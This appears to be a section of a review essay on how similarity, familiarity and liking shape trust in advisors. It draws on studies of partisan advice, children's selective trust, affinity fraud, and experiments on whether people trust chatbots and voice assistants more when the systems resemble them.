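In *Sincere or motivated?*, Zhang and Rand (2023) assigned advisors at random, which avoided the problem of participants choosing their own. They recruited 1,605 left-leaning Democrats and 1,601 right-leaning Republicans and asked them to rate the accuracy of a news headline from 1 to 7. The headlines had little to do with politics; one reported a cardiologist's opinion of the keto diet. The correct answer was the average rating of three professional fact-checkers.

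Each participant then saw a rating from either a Democrat who had voted for Joe Biden or a Republican who had voted for Donald Trump, and gave a second rating. Advisers from both parties gave the same rating, which was always correct because the researchers had found real voters from each party who gave the fact-checkers' answer.

Democrats moved less towards the advice when it came from a Republican. For someone who started two points away from the correct rating, the difference was roughly a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. Republicans showed no reliable difference. With this many participants, the effect among Democrats is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small.

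Because the advice was always right, any extra weight Democrats gave to fellow Democrats made them more accurate. Their losses came from giving Republicans too little weight. This fits Malmendier and colleagues' model, in which the harm comes from neglecting dissimilar people.

Zhang and Rand found that a larger reward for accuracy did not shrink the gap between co-partisan and opposing advice. They had expected it to, because they thought partisans dislike agreeing with the other side and will give up some accuracy to avoid it. They told some participants that the second rating was worth up to 1 cent and others that it was worth up to $10. At the higher stake, a rating one point off earned $8, two points off $2, and three points off nothing.

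They also asked participants which party's voters had rated the headlines better, and how sure they were. Members of both parties favoured their own side, Democrats much more strongly, and again it made no difference whether a good answer was worth 1 cent or $10. In fact, the two parties' first ratings were equally accurate, with an average error of 2.05 points each. Finally, the researchers told participants that one party's voters had done better in 17 of 20 comparisons. Those told that their own side had won became about 12 percentage points more confident in it, while those told that the other side had won shifted about 19 points towards it.

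So Democrats seem to have discounted Republican advice because they sincerely but wrongly thought Republicans were worse at the task. It is less clear why Republicans did not discount Democratic advice in the same way. Timing may be part of the reason, because Zhang and Rand collected their data between 12 January and 9 February 2021, in the weeks after the attack on the US Capitol. Many Democrats may then have had an unusually low opinion of the judgment of anyone described as a Trump voter. An experiment run in another year, or with advisors described in more neutral terms, might find a different asymmetry or none.

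### Why people do it

Marks and colleagues explain their result by the halo effect, the tendency for a good opinion of someone in one respect to spill over into others. A participant likes a source who shares her politics, and then thinks he is better at judging shapes. This explanation is compatible with sincere false belief, since the halo effect is one way people come to hold such a belief. Zhang and Rand's result is evidence against a preference, meaning that people know the opponent's advice is just as good and still dislike taking it.

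In the shape experiment, a preference for hearing from political allies could explain more of the effect. Marks and colleagues estimated how much of the effect of shared politics came through participants' ratings of competence. The share was about 40% in both samples for the choice of whom to consult, and the rest could be due to that preference. Competence ratings accounted for practically the whole effect on how far an answer swayed participants once they had heard it, which agrees with Zhang and Rand. Perhaps people choose whom to hear from partly for pleasure and weigh advice mostly by how good they think it is. These estimates are only suggestive, though, because nobody varied the competence ratings experimentally, and something else could have driven both the ratings and the choices.

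A false belief about competence seems unlikely to explain the effect for cola. Few people would say that Pepsi drinkers are good at picking funds, though Malmendier and colleagues did not ask. They suggest that the effect could come from distorted beliefs, from preference, or from a habit of following similar people. People like us often do know things that matter to us, so we may learn to follow them and then do so even where it makes no sense. One finding fits the habit explanation. Participants could click a link to read more about most of the options, and on choices where they did, the effect was smaller for 21 of the 25 traits. But the difference was statistically reliable for only six, and participants chose when to click. Those who cared more about a choice may have been both more curious and harder to sway.

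Because only 2 cents were at stake, a mild preference would explain the cola result equally well. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a $10 prize, which would be the obvious test.

The explanations call for different remedies, because evidence about who is accurate should correct a false belief but would not change a preference. The results of the two political experiments seem to conflict on whether such evidence works. Zhang and Rand's participants readily changed their minds when they read that one side had won 17 of 20 comparisons. Marks and colleagues' participants watched a skilled political opponent get about 16 of 20 shapes right and still rated him below an ally who got 10. One likely reason is that Zhang and Rand gave participants a final tally, whereas Marks and colleagues' participants had to keep count over several minutes while also answering questions about politics.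 Zhang and Rand did not check whether their participants went on to take more advice from the other party, so even this encouraging result shows only a change in what people said they believed.

### When people seek out dissimilar advisors

People favour similar advisors more for some kinds of question than for others. Meng, Chen and Bartels (2015), in *Reasoning About Diverse Evidence in Preference Predictions*, told 201 people about a film they had never seen and let them choose three of twelve ordinary film-goers to get opinions from. The film-goers were ranked by how closely their tastes matched the participant's. Among participants who had to predict how much they would like the film themselves, 51% chose the three most similar reviewers. The figure was lower among those who had to predict something more factual: 39% for critical acclaim, 27% for how much the average person would like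 the film, and 25% for how much money it would make.

This is sensible, since a film's earnings depend on all sorts of people. But participants still preferred similar reviewers for the more factual questions. The reviewers they chose had an average rank of 4.8, compared with 6.5 for random choice, although some participants may just have started at the top of the list.

A second experiment, with 398 people, examined how they used a dissimilar person's opinion. Every participant first learned that the most similar reviewer had given the film 9 out of 10. Some then learned that the least similar reviewer had liked it nearly as much. Those predicting their own enjoyment lowered their forecast by 1.8 points on a ten-point scale, while those predicting box-office success or the average person's opinion did not lower theirs. Yet when Meng and colleagues had described a similar situation to another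 group and asked how they would reason, 61% said that the dissimilar person's praise would make them more likely to expect to enjoy the film.

In the cola experiment, similarity swayed people on matters of fact as well as matters of taste. Of all the question categories, the effect was weakest for true-or-false questions and strongest for questions about funds, which were just as factual.

In three studies, Gino, Shang and Croson (2009), in *The impact of information from similar or different advisors on judgment*, reported that people gave more weight to similar advisors when judging their own actions, but more weight to different advisors when judging the behaviour of others. The researchers proposed that the difference arose from how difficult each judgment was and how informative the advice seemed. An overseer asking how strangers will use an AI system is judging the behaviour of others,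 so the finding would be reassuring if it were solid.

Until somebody repeats these studies, the reversal should be given little weight compared with the larger and better documented experiments. Many Co-Authors (2023), a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators recorded the source of the data in their joint papers, followed allegations, which Gino denies, that data in several of her other papers had been fabricated. In a statement on the site, Rachel Croson writes that TESS, a service that runs survey experiments for academics, carried out the first study and that Gino ran the second and third. Croson never had the raw data for those two, and the co-authors do not currently have access to the data for any of the three. Her statement does not allege that anything is wrong with the results, but neither co-author could check them.

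### Shared background outside the laboratory

Swindlers have long acted as though similarity earns trust. The US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), calls their approach affinity fraud. According to the SEC's *Stopping Affinity Fraud in Your Community* (2023), the fraudsters frequently belong to the religious or ethnic community they target, or pretend to, and often enlist its respected leaders. The SEC's *Affinity Fraud Cases* (2023, since extended) lists charges against 17 people over a $300 million cryptocurrency scheme aimed at Latinos.

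*Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* (Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2015) examined 376 Ponzi schemes that the SEC prosecuted between 1988 and 2012. A Ponzi scheme pays its earlier investors with money from later ones, so it lasts only as long as people keep trusting it. The average scheme ran for a little over four years, and those in which the swindler and victims had some tie tended to last longer.

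This is consistent with shared background making investors less wary, but the data cannot establish it. The SEC mentioned ties of family and friendship most often, with a common religion a close second, so much of the effect may come from knowing the swindler personally. Victims may also be slow to report a member of their own congregation, which would make a scheme last longer even if they had trusted him no more than a stranger. The sample also contains only frauds, so it cannot show how many people took advice from an honest member of their own community and did well.

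Similarity helped patients in one medical experiment. In *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019) randomly assigned Black men in Oakland, California, to Black or non-Black male doctors. Before the consultation, the two groups chose similar numbers of preventive services. After meeting their doctors, the men who saw a Black doctor were much more likely to choose each service, especially the invasive ones.

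Random assignment makes this far stronger evidence that a shared background changes what people do than the fraud data is. But it doesn't isolate the weight patients gave to the same words, because the doctors could say different things. A Black doctor may have explained the tests better to these patients, or the patients may have told him more. The gap opened only after the men met their doctors, which suggests that something in the conversation mattered.

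Malmendier and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in careers, using US census survey data from 2005 to 2020. Young workers were more likely to enter an occupation if older people of their own ethnicity were overrepresented in it locally, and less likely after layoffs among those older workers. The pattern held only between people of the same gender, which makes it harder to explain by access to information, since a daughter can presumably hear about her father's trade as easily as a son can. But as the researchers acknowledge, people of the same ethnicity, gender and neighbourhood may do well in the same jobs, in which case following one's elders would be good judgment.

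The Oakland patients benefited because preventive care was worth having and they would otherwise have taken less of it. People generally take too little advice, so a messenger they find easier to believe will often help them, provided the messenger is right. The investors in a Ponzi scheme were just as ready to listen to someone from their own group, and a little more of the usual reluctance to take advice would have saved them a great deal of money.

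## Familiarity and liking as separate causes of trust

An investor who lost her savings to a man from her own church may have trusted him because he shared her faith, because she had known him for ten years, or because she liked him. These causes often occur together, since people tend to spend time with others like themselves and grow fond of some of them. But one can be present without another. Someone may have a familiar colleague of twenty years who votes the other way, or meet a stranger who shares their home-town accent, and may like both of them or neither.

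The difference matters for reducing misplaced trust because an organisation can pair an overseer with people unlike her, but they will become familiar to her after a few years of working together. The experiments on cola and politics used only strangers, so they cannot show the effect of familiarity. Research on young children has done more to separate the causes.

### Two informants and an unknown object

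Developmental psychologists often study children's trust by having two people contradict each other. A child sees an object she cannot name, such as a metal bathroom hook, and the experimenter asks which person she would like to ask about it. One person then calls it a "linz" and the other a "slod", and the experimenter asks her which name she thinks is right. Both names are invented, so the child has little basis for choosing except who said them.

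*Choosing your informant* (Corriveau and Harris, 2009) used this procedure with 61 children aged 3 to 5. The informants were two teachers, only one of whom the child knew. Each teacher was the familiar one for about half the children, so her looks or manner could not explain a preference for the familiar teacher. Children of all three ages favoured the teacher they knew, choosing her 64% to 78% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

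Kinzler, Corriveau and Harris (2011), in *Children's selective trust in native-accented speakers*, tested whether children trust a stranger who sounds like them. English-speaking children aged 4 and 5 heard two women speak for about ten seconds each, one with an American accent and one with a Spanish accent. Both women were bilingual and had recorded both accents, so each sounded native to some children and foreign to others. The women then silently demonstrated different uses for an object, such as rolling a wooden orange juicer along a table or hammering with it. The 23 children in the first experiment accepted the use shown by the native-accented speaker 67% of the time. In a second experiment, with 20 children, the women had spoken only nonsense, and the figure was 70%. Understanding the native-accented speaker better therefore does not explain the children's preference for her.

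A child's own accent is also familiar to her, though, because she has usually heard it more than any other. Kinzler and her co-workers had also found earlier that 5-year-olds prefer children with a native accent as friends. So the experiment rules out familiarity with the person as the cause of their trust, but not familiarity with the accent, or liking. Kinzler and colleagues think children treat native speakers as guides to how things are done in their own community. That would be sensible, since tools and the ways people use them vary from place to place.

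### When the favoured informant is wrong

Corriveau and Harris then showed the children four ordinary objects. One teacher named all four correctly, and the other got them all wrong, for example calling a brush a plate. The children then went back to unknown objects. Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris (*Accuracy Trumps Accent in Children's Endorsement of Object Labels*, 2013) ran the same test with native and foreign accents. The table shows how often children chose the familiar teacher or the native speaker, combining both kinds of question.

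| Favoured informant | Age | At first | After she was right | After she was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar teacher | 3 | 68% | 66% | 60% |
| Familiar teacher | 4 | 64% | 93% | 49% |
| Familiar teacher | 5 | 78% | 89% | 18% |
| Native speaker | 3 | 65% | 73% | 49% |
| Native speaker | 4 | 70% | 88% | 30% |
| Native speaker | 5 | 78% | 80% | 25% |

By age 5, children trusted whoever had been accurate. The 3-year-olds did not reliably change their minds about a familiar teacher who had been wrong, but they stopped favouring a native speaker who had been wrong. The 4-year-olds became indifferent to the inaccurate teacher and turned against the inaccurate native speaker. Trust based on familiarity may therefore be harder to undo than trust based on a shared accent, but this compares two separate experiments, and each figure in the last two columns comes from only 9 to 12 children.

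The younger children had not simply missed their teacher's mistakes. Every child gave the right name for each ordinary object, even after hearing a teacher get it wrong. Immediately afterwards, 3-year-olds whose own teacher had been wrong correctly answered 67% of questions about how good the two teachers had been. Four unknown objects later, they answered only 27% correctly. Among 4-year-olds, the figure fell from 75% to 54%. Scores fell little or not at all when the familiar teacher had been accurate. General forgetfulness is unlikely to explain the decline, because in a separate experiment Corriveau and Harris (2009) found that children of 3 and 4 still preferred the more accurate of two informants up to a week later. The children seem to have either misremembered or discounted the errors of someone they already trusted.

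Children may also have made excuses for the familiar teacher. When the experimenter asked whether a teacher had made a mistake because she didn't know the word or because she was "just pretending", about 45% of children chose pretending for the familiar teacher and 23% for the unfamiliar one, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. In the accent experiment, seven children accepted a wrong name for an ordinary object, always from the native speaker. When the experimenter asked "What is this really?", all seven gave the right name.

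### Knowing someone and liking them

Children might believe a familiar teacher because they know her or because they like her. Corriveau and Harris asked the preschool teachers to rate how close they were to each child and how much conflict they had. Neither rating predicted the child's trust. This seems to be only weak evidence against liking as the cause, because neither teacher reported a distant relationship with any child and the ratings therefore varied little.

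Corriveau and Harris favour liking as the explanation, or more exactly a history of friendly contact. They cite early results from a study in which children whose attachment to their mothers had seemed avoidant at 14 months did not trust their mother's word over a stranger's at ages 4 and 5, whereas securely attached children did. Both groups presumably knew their mothers very well, so familiarity alone was not enough. They also cite an experiment with two animal puppets, one of which caressed the experimenter while the other hit him. When the puppets later disagreed about a hidden object, children were more likely to believe the nice one. The children did not know either puppet well, so they can favour a nice informant without much familiarity. Believing the nice puppet was not necessarily a mistake, since someone who hits people may also be more likely to lie.

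Alternatively, the familiar teacher may have earned the children's trust by being right about many things. Corriveau and Harris doubt this, partly because 3-year-olds' trust in her did not change when she made errors, and partly because older children, who had presumably heard more true statements from teachers, did not favour her more. The second reason is weak because, although their statistical test found no effect of age, the 5-year-olds chose the familiar teacher 78% of the time, compared with 68% and 64% for the younger groups.

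Corriveau and Harris note that adults come to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, even if they don't recognise them. People also tend to rate a claim as truer if they have come across it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a repeated claim is easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. This is different from trusting a familiar person, because a claim can become more believable even if nobody remembers who made it. But a long-standing informant has more opportunities to repeat his claims, so he may benefit from this effect as well as from being familiar.

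### How far the children's results can be trusted

*The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) reports three meta-analyses covering 51 studies and 88 experiments with children aged 3 to 6. When the informants differed only in knowledge, children favoured the more knowledgeable one, with a medium to large effect. When they differed only in social characteristics, such as niceness, children favoured the more appealing one about as clearly. When knowledge and social appeal conflicted, children aged 4 to 6 consistently chose the knowledgeable informant with the unattractive trait, but 3-year-olds did not reliably do so.

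So the change with age is well supported, but the meta-analyses do not show which social cause matters most. *Development of strategic social information seeking* (Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues, 2021) uses a broad category of social characteristics that includes familiarity, accent and gender.

Critics of the method argue that an adult who calls a spoon a duck is behaving very strangely, and a child may ignore her afterwards because she seems to be playing, without having formed any view of her knowledge. *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?* (Guerrero, Sebastián-Enesco and colleagues, 2020) reviews this objection, along with evidence that the same child often answers differently when tested again or when the informants appear in a different order. Averages over many children can still be reliable despite this noise, but the method is a poor way to tell which individual children are too trusting.

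Guerrero and colleagues also ran a version with a less absurd mistake. They gave 114 schoolchildren and 57 university students science questions with two conflicting answers, one from their own science teacher and one from a website. On one easy question, either the teacher or the website gave an invented word, "cratting", for the sound a dog makes. Nearly everyone chose "barking", yet most did not trust the mistaken source less on the next two questions. The 10-year-olds even chose that source more often. One mistake is weak evidence that a source is unreliable, so ignoring it may be reasonable. Still, the errors that overseers have to catch are usually closer to this one than to an error as absurd as calling a spoon a duck.

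### Children's trust in machines

Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, gave 180 Chinese preschoolers, aged about 4 on average, an accurate or inaccurate informant, which was a person, a robot or a voice assistant. The children trusted robots and voice assistants based on their past accuracy, but they trusted people in general, including those who had been wrong. Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, studied 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5 and found a similar leniency towards people only among the younger ones.

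These results suggest that small children give people, but not machines, the benefit of the doubt. They do not show whether this changes after a child has lived with a voice assistant for years, by which time it may be as familiar as a teacher. They also do not show a general preference for people. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* describes an experiment in which children tended to prefer a robot as a teacher and as a friend, particularly when it had been reliable.

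### Why a hopeful first impression lasts

Adults are much better than 3-year-olds at keeping track of accuracy, but they can still hold on to a good first impression too long. Leong and Zaki (2017), in *Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking*, had 26 people watch three fictitious financial advisors predict whether a stock would rise or fall. The advisors were right 75%, 50% and 25% of the time. Before each prediction, participants bet for or against the advisor, then learned whether the advisor was right. They played 36 rounds with each advisor and bet for the best one in 84% of rounds, the middle one in 67% and the worst one in 23%.

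The middle advisor was right half the time, so betting on him rather than against him did not lower participants' expected earnings at this stage. But participants later had to predict a stock themselves, and they followed his advice 68% of the time even though the stock's recent movements were a better guide, which reduced their earnings. At the end they estimated his accuracy at 58%, a modest overestimate.

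Leong and Zaki compared two models of how participants learned. In both, participants start with an expectation of the advisor's accuracy and revise it after each prediction. In the first, they revise it by Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating beliefs on evidence. In the second, they give too little weight to results that contradict their current expectation, and even less the further that expectation is from 50%. The second model fitted 19 of the 26 participants better, and its average estimate of their starting expectation was 62%.

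Suppose a participant is unsure whether an advisor is right 75% of the time or only guessing. A correct prediction is 1.5 times as likely from a skilled advisor as from a guesser, and a wrong one is twice as likely from a guesser. After one of each, the participant should multiply the odds that the advisor is skilled by 1.5/2, which lowers them by a quarter. In the biased model, a participant who expects the advisor to be right 62% of the time treats the wrong prediction as only 1.6 times as likely from a guesser, so the odds fall by just 7%. If the participant expects 70%, the odds rise by about 5%, even though the advisor has been right half the time.

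Inflated trust lasts only if the learner both starts with high expectations and updates in a biased way. If she starts with high expectations but updates without bias, the evidence gradually corrects her mistake. In Leong and Zaki's simulations, such a learner was as likely to bet against the coin-tossing advisor as for him after 20 rounds. If her updating is biased but she expects only 50% accuracy, she has no favourable expectation for the bias to preserve. A lucky or unlucky early run might make her overrate or underrate the advisor, but on average her errors would not favour him.

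In a second experiment, with 30 people, Leong and Zaki shaped participants' first impressions by giving each advisor a star rating. Two advisors were guessing, but one had three stars and the other had two. Participants followed the three-star advisor's recommendations 74% of the time and the two-star advisor's 48%, although they had watched both perform equally badly. A third experiment used real ratings from earlier participants, in the hope that the crowd's opinion would be more accurate. Those ratings were also too generous and made the next group even more optimistic.

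The advisors were photographs of strangers with neutral expressions, so these experiments did not test similarity or liking. But either could plausibly make people optimistic about an advisor at first, as the stars did, and biased updating could then preserve that optimism.

### What long acquaintance does give

Knowing an informant for a long time can also provide a track record, which is good evidence. In each round of the repeated trust game, a player entrusts money to the same partner, who decides how much to give back. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* (2026), which pooled 68 studies with over 8,000 participants, reports that the partner's record of giving money back had by far the largest influence on how trust developed. Participants learned from that record whether or not the partner belonged to their own group. The result is encouraging, but it concerns honesty more than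 accuracy, and players normally learn straight away what their partner has done.

People may also learn less from each new result over time. In *Trusting wisely?*, 96 children aged 6 to 11 played 40 rounds of a trust game with one trustworthy and one untrustworthy partner, and changed their behaviour less as the game went on. That makes sense if a partner's character is fixed, because each new round adds little to what the child already knows. Learning less over time is riskier with an informant that can change, such as an AI system whose developer updates it.

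Children can even revise earlier beliefs after learning about a speaker's track record. In *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020) had 42 five-year-olds listen to two strangers disagree about which of two objects was a "Mido". The children learned only afterwards that one of the strangers misnamed ordinary objects. When asked again about the Mido, 69% chose the object that the reliable speaker had pointed to. The researchers excluded children who could not remember who had said what, because the task required this memory.

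Children who recognize which informant is more accurate do not always rely on her. *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?* combines four studies with 374 children. The 7-year-olds correctly identified the more accurate of two informants 88% of the time, but accepted her answer to a new question only 59% of the time.

The reviewer at the health information service may have read two thousand of the AI system's drafts, but if she has found out whether the draft was right in only thirty cases, those thirty are her only evidence of its accuracy. Even if 27 were right, her estimate of 90% accuracy would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The other 1,970 drafts have made the system more familiar to her without adding to that evidence.

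## Do people trust AI systems more when the systems resemble them?

An AI system has no home town or party membership, but researchers have tried several ways of making one resemble its user. A system can state the user's opinions, imitate her personality or dialect, or justify its advice by the values she cares about most. It can also claim to belong to her group. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) gave a GPT-4.1 chatbot a partisan identity as well as a position on a political issue. A system can also make the same mistakes as its user, though she would learn this only by working with it.

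A developer can set most of the traits that make an AI system resemble its user with a few lines of instructions, so these traits are weaker evidence of reliability than they would be in a person. A colleague who shares a reviewer's view of a herbal supplement presumably had some reason for it, whereas a chatbot may express that view only because the reviewer's earlier messages hinted at it.

### Early work with computer voices

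Research on whether people prefer machines like themselves predates today's chatbots. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) gave computers dominant or submissive personalities in an experiment with 48 people, and concluded that people respond to such personalities as they would to similar human ones. In *Does computer-synthesized speech manifest personality?*, Nass and Lee (2001) had introverts and extroverts listen to book reviews on a shopping website, read by a synthetic voice that sounded introverted or extroverted. Participants preferred the voice that matched their own personality, and this preference extended to the reviews and the reviewer, although the voice was plainly artificial and its personality had nothing to do with the books.

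Accent had a similar effect. In *Similarity is More Important than Expertise*, Dahlbäck, Wang and colleagues (2007) played travel tips about New York or Stockholm to 48 American and 48 Swedish students. The speakers had American or Swedish accents, and the places were fictitious so that the same tips could be used for both cities. Students recognised that local speakers probably knew the city better, although the difference for New York was not statistically significant. Yet Americans rated the information 6.7 out of 10 when the accent was American and 6.1 when it was Swedish, while Swedes rated it 6.0 when the accent was American and 6.4 when it was Swedish. This preference may have been partly sensible, because the tips concerned restaurants and nightclubs, and people from the same country may have similar tastes. The voices were also recordings of real people, so the experiment is weak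 evidence about trust in machines.

It is unclear how much of this work still applies. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) cites several later studies with similar results, including one in which drivers liked and trusted an in-car assistant more when its personality matched theirs. But the early experiments rested on the theory that people treat computers as social beings, and Heyselaar (2023) argues in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* that people no longer treat desktop computers this way.

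### A chatbot that shares the user's opinion

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) reports the largest experiment to compare resemblance in personality with resemblance in opinion in a modern chatbot. The researchers recruited a representative sample of 1,000 UK adults and measured how extroverted each one was. Participants then answered four questions about one of five topics, such as whether space exploration is worth the money or whether the rich should pay more tax. Each discussed the topic for three to five minutes with a GPT-5 model. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the proposal, and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert. Afterwards, participants rated the model and answered the four questions again.

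Participants trusted the model more when it shared their opinion. Trust rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of closer agreement (standardised coefficient 0.218). The coefficient for perceived competence was 0.19. These effects are modest, and opinion accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. Still, someone who leaned clearly to one side trusted an agreeing model about half a point more on a five-point scale than a disagreeing one.

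Sharing a personality with the model did not increase trust. Introverts and extroverts trusted the extroverted model equally, but introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may have struggled to keep a conversation going with a reserved partner. The instructions also made the introverted model less agreeable and less conscientious on a standard personality test, so introverts may have disliked something other than its introversion. The result conflicts with Nass and Lee's. Listeners do not have to reply to a synthetic voice reading a review, which may be why a quiet voice bothered introverts less.

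The experiment's main limitation is that none of the five topics has a right answer, so it shows that agreement increases trust but not that the trust was misplaced. Participants also did not have to rely on the model for anything. In a sample conversation, the agreeing model responded to the participant's remarks with "Exactly!" and "I'm with you!", so some of the extra trust may have been a response to encouragement rather than to the agreement itself.

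### Moving towards the model they trusted less

Participants also rated the agreeing model as more persuasive, but their opinions moved further towards the disagreeing one. The table shows both results for people who started one point from neutral on an opinion scale from −2 to 2, calculated from the straight lines that Eder and colleagues fitted to their data.

| Participant's first opinion | Model argued | Trust (1–5) | Rated persuasiveness (1–5) | Movement towards the model's side |
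|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | For | 3.7 | 3.9 | 0.00 |
| For | Against | 3.2 | 3.4 | 0.32 |
| Against | Against | 3.7 | 3.9 | 0.11 |
| Against | For | 3.1 | 3.3 | 0.38 |

Eder and colleagues consider whether a ceiling effect could explain this, since someone already at the end of the scale cannot move further in that direction. They argue against it because only 3% of participants had reached the end. That seems right, since the average movement was only about 0.2 points and few people would have been too close to the end to move that far. They suggest instead that models may be unusually good at persuading people who disagree with them.

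But regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. People's answers vary a little each time they answer the same questions, so someone whose first answers were extreme will tend to give milder ones the second time, even without a conversation in between. This drift moves her away from a model that agrees with her and towards one that disagrees. Suppose everyone drifts 15% of the way back to neutral (0), and every conversation moves people 0.2 points towards the model's side, whether or not they already agreed with it. Someone who starts at 1 would drift to 0.85. An agreeing model would then raise her to 1.05, while a disagreeing one would lower her to 0.65. Her total shift would be 0.05 towards the agreeing model or 0.35 towards the disagreeing one, which are almost exactly the averages in the table.

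A 15% drift would not be surprising for a four-item questionnaire, but the experiment did not measure drift, because no group answered twice without a conversation in between.

Even without any drift, people could move further towards a disagreeing model because its position is further from their own. If a model's position is 1.4 on the scale, it is 0.4 points from someone at 1 and 2.4 points from someone at −1. If both people give the model's position a weight of 0.15, the first moves 0.06 points towards it and the second moves 0.36. The data can therefore be explained without assuming that disagreeing models are especially persuasive.

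The conversations did change opinions, though. Among people who started out neutral, those who talked to the model arguing in favour ended about 0.4 points higher than those who talked to the one arguing against. Drift would have affected both groups equally, so it doesn't explain the difference. The persuasiveness ratings were a poor measure of this influence, so an overseer asked which of two systems was more convincing might name the one that hadn't changed her opinion.

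### Dialect and values

Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, found no gain in trust when a chatbot wrote in the user's own dialect, although such a gain might be expected if a shared accent makes a speaker more credible. They recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 people who used queer slang, and asked them hard questions about details in two short videos. The chatbot's suggestions were in standard American English for one video and in the participant's own variety for the other. Participants could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance, using GPT-4 to translate them and then asking other people whether they sounded right.

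Speakers of African American English trusted the standard-English chatbot slightly more (by 0.19 standard deviations) and accepted its suggestions slightly more often (by 0.12 standard deviations). Users of queer slang showed no reliable difference in trust or reliance between the two chatbots. They felt more socially connected to the one that used slang, but also found it more frustrating.

Some participants thought the imitation was mocking or fake. One wrote that the chatbot using African American English "sounds like a joke and not natural". Others expected an AI system to sound formal. Standard English is also familiar to the participants from daily life and other chatbots, and this familiarity may have counteracted any effect of similarity. Basoah and colleagues measured how often people accepted suggestions, but not how often they accepted wrong ones, so their results cannot show whether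 either style led people into error.

Shared values are harder to fake with a few phrases, and people seem to want something more complicated than agreement. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. Three AI advisors commented on each dilemma. The first recommended the option the participant's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons based on the competing value. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

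When asked which advisor they would rather consult, participants chose the third 40% of the time, compared with about 32% for the first and 30% for the second. Perhaps they wanted an opinion they had not already considered, from someone who cared about the same things. But Park and colleagues inferred each participant's favoured option from a questionnaire, so some may have preferred the other one. When the researchers asked about using the advisors for new tasks, preferences shifted towards the advisor that matched both their decision and their reasons, though there was no clear favourite. Participants rejected all three advisors 12% of the time when the task was to give advice, and 38% of the time when it was to act on their behalf.

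Like the topics in Eder and colleagues' experiment, these dilemmas have no right answers.

### When the machine is wrong

A chatbot's verdict in political fact-checking can be plainly right or wrong. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) asked 705 Americans how much they trusted eight political headlines, half of them false, before and after checking each one with a chatbot. One chatbot drew on left-leaning news outlets and was instructed to reflect left-wing principles, and the other was its right-wing counterpart. Both also cited independent fact-checkers where possible, and both were right about most headlines.

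People followed the chatbots' verdicts even when those verdicts were wrong. In the first of two studies, trust in a true headline fell by about 1 point on a five-point scale when a chatbot called it false, and trust in a false headline rose by about 0.45 when a chatbot called it true. A chatbot that shared a person's politics raised trust in true headlines slightly more than an opposing one, but political match had no detectable effect on trust in false headlines. The main analysis did not test whether people accepted wrong verdicts more readily from their own side, and there were too few wrong verdicts for a strong test.

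Political similarity mattered much more when people could choose their chatbot. In the second study, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one, which was somewhat less accurate. Similarly, in the experiment with coloured shapes, politics affected whom people consulted more than it affected how much an answer swayed them.

Users may react more strongly if they think a chatbot is biased. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 people, found that perceiving a chatbot as politically biased made it less effective at correcting misconceptions. Participants in the study by He and colleagues could see the sources behind each verdict, which may have reassured them.

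Resemblance can even make people more wary. In *Busting the one-voice-fits-all myth* (2023), a voice assistant gave 401 people misinformation about COVID-19. Extroverts liked an extroverted assistant, while introverts had no preference. But automatically matching the assistant's personality to the user's seemed to make people resist the misinformation, and as many as 38% of unvaccinated people became more favourable to vaccination after hearing it.

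The clearest evidence that people overrate machines like themselves concerns machines that make mistakes on the questions people find hard. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022), 596 people judged whether someone in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater wanted a second date. After each first answer, they saw a computer's advice and could change their minds. The advice was equally accurate for every group, but one group's advice was wrong only on questions that most people found hard, another's was wrong only on questions that most people found easy, and a third's was wrong at random.

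For the first 25 questions, participants learned whether they and the aid had been right. Even so, they rated the aid with human-like errors as about 74% accurate and the one with the opposite errors as about 68% accurate. If the groups were of equal size, the aids' true accuracy averaged about 75%, so participants' mistake was mainly to underrate the aid unlike them.

They also switched to the human-like aid's answer more often when it contradicted them.

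| Aid's errors | Switched when the aid was right | Switched when the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| On questions people find hard | 47% | 34% |
| Random | 37% | 21% |
| On questions people find easy | 36% | 12% |

Much of the difference in the last column may come from the questions rather than from misplaced trust. The human-like aid gave wrong advice on hard questions, where participants who had the right answer were probably unsure of it, while the opposite aid gave wrong advice on easy ones, where they would have been confident. The accuracy ratings are therefore better evidence of a bias than the switching.

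Participants ended up slightly more accurate with the aid whose errors were unlike theirs. It contradicted them on 57% of questions, compared with 26% for the human-like aid, so it had more chances to correct them. When the human-like aid was wrong, it usually repeated a mistake that participants had already made, and they kept their wrong answers. These errors do not appear in the table because the participants did not switch answers.

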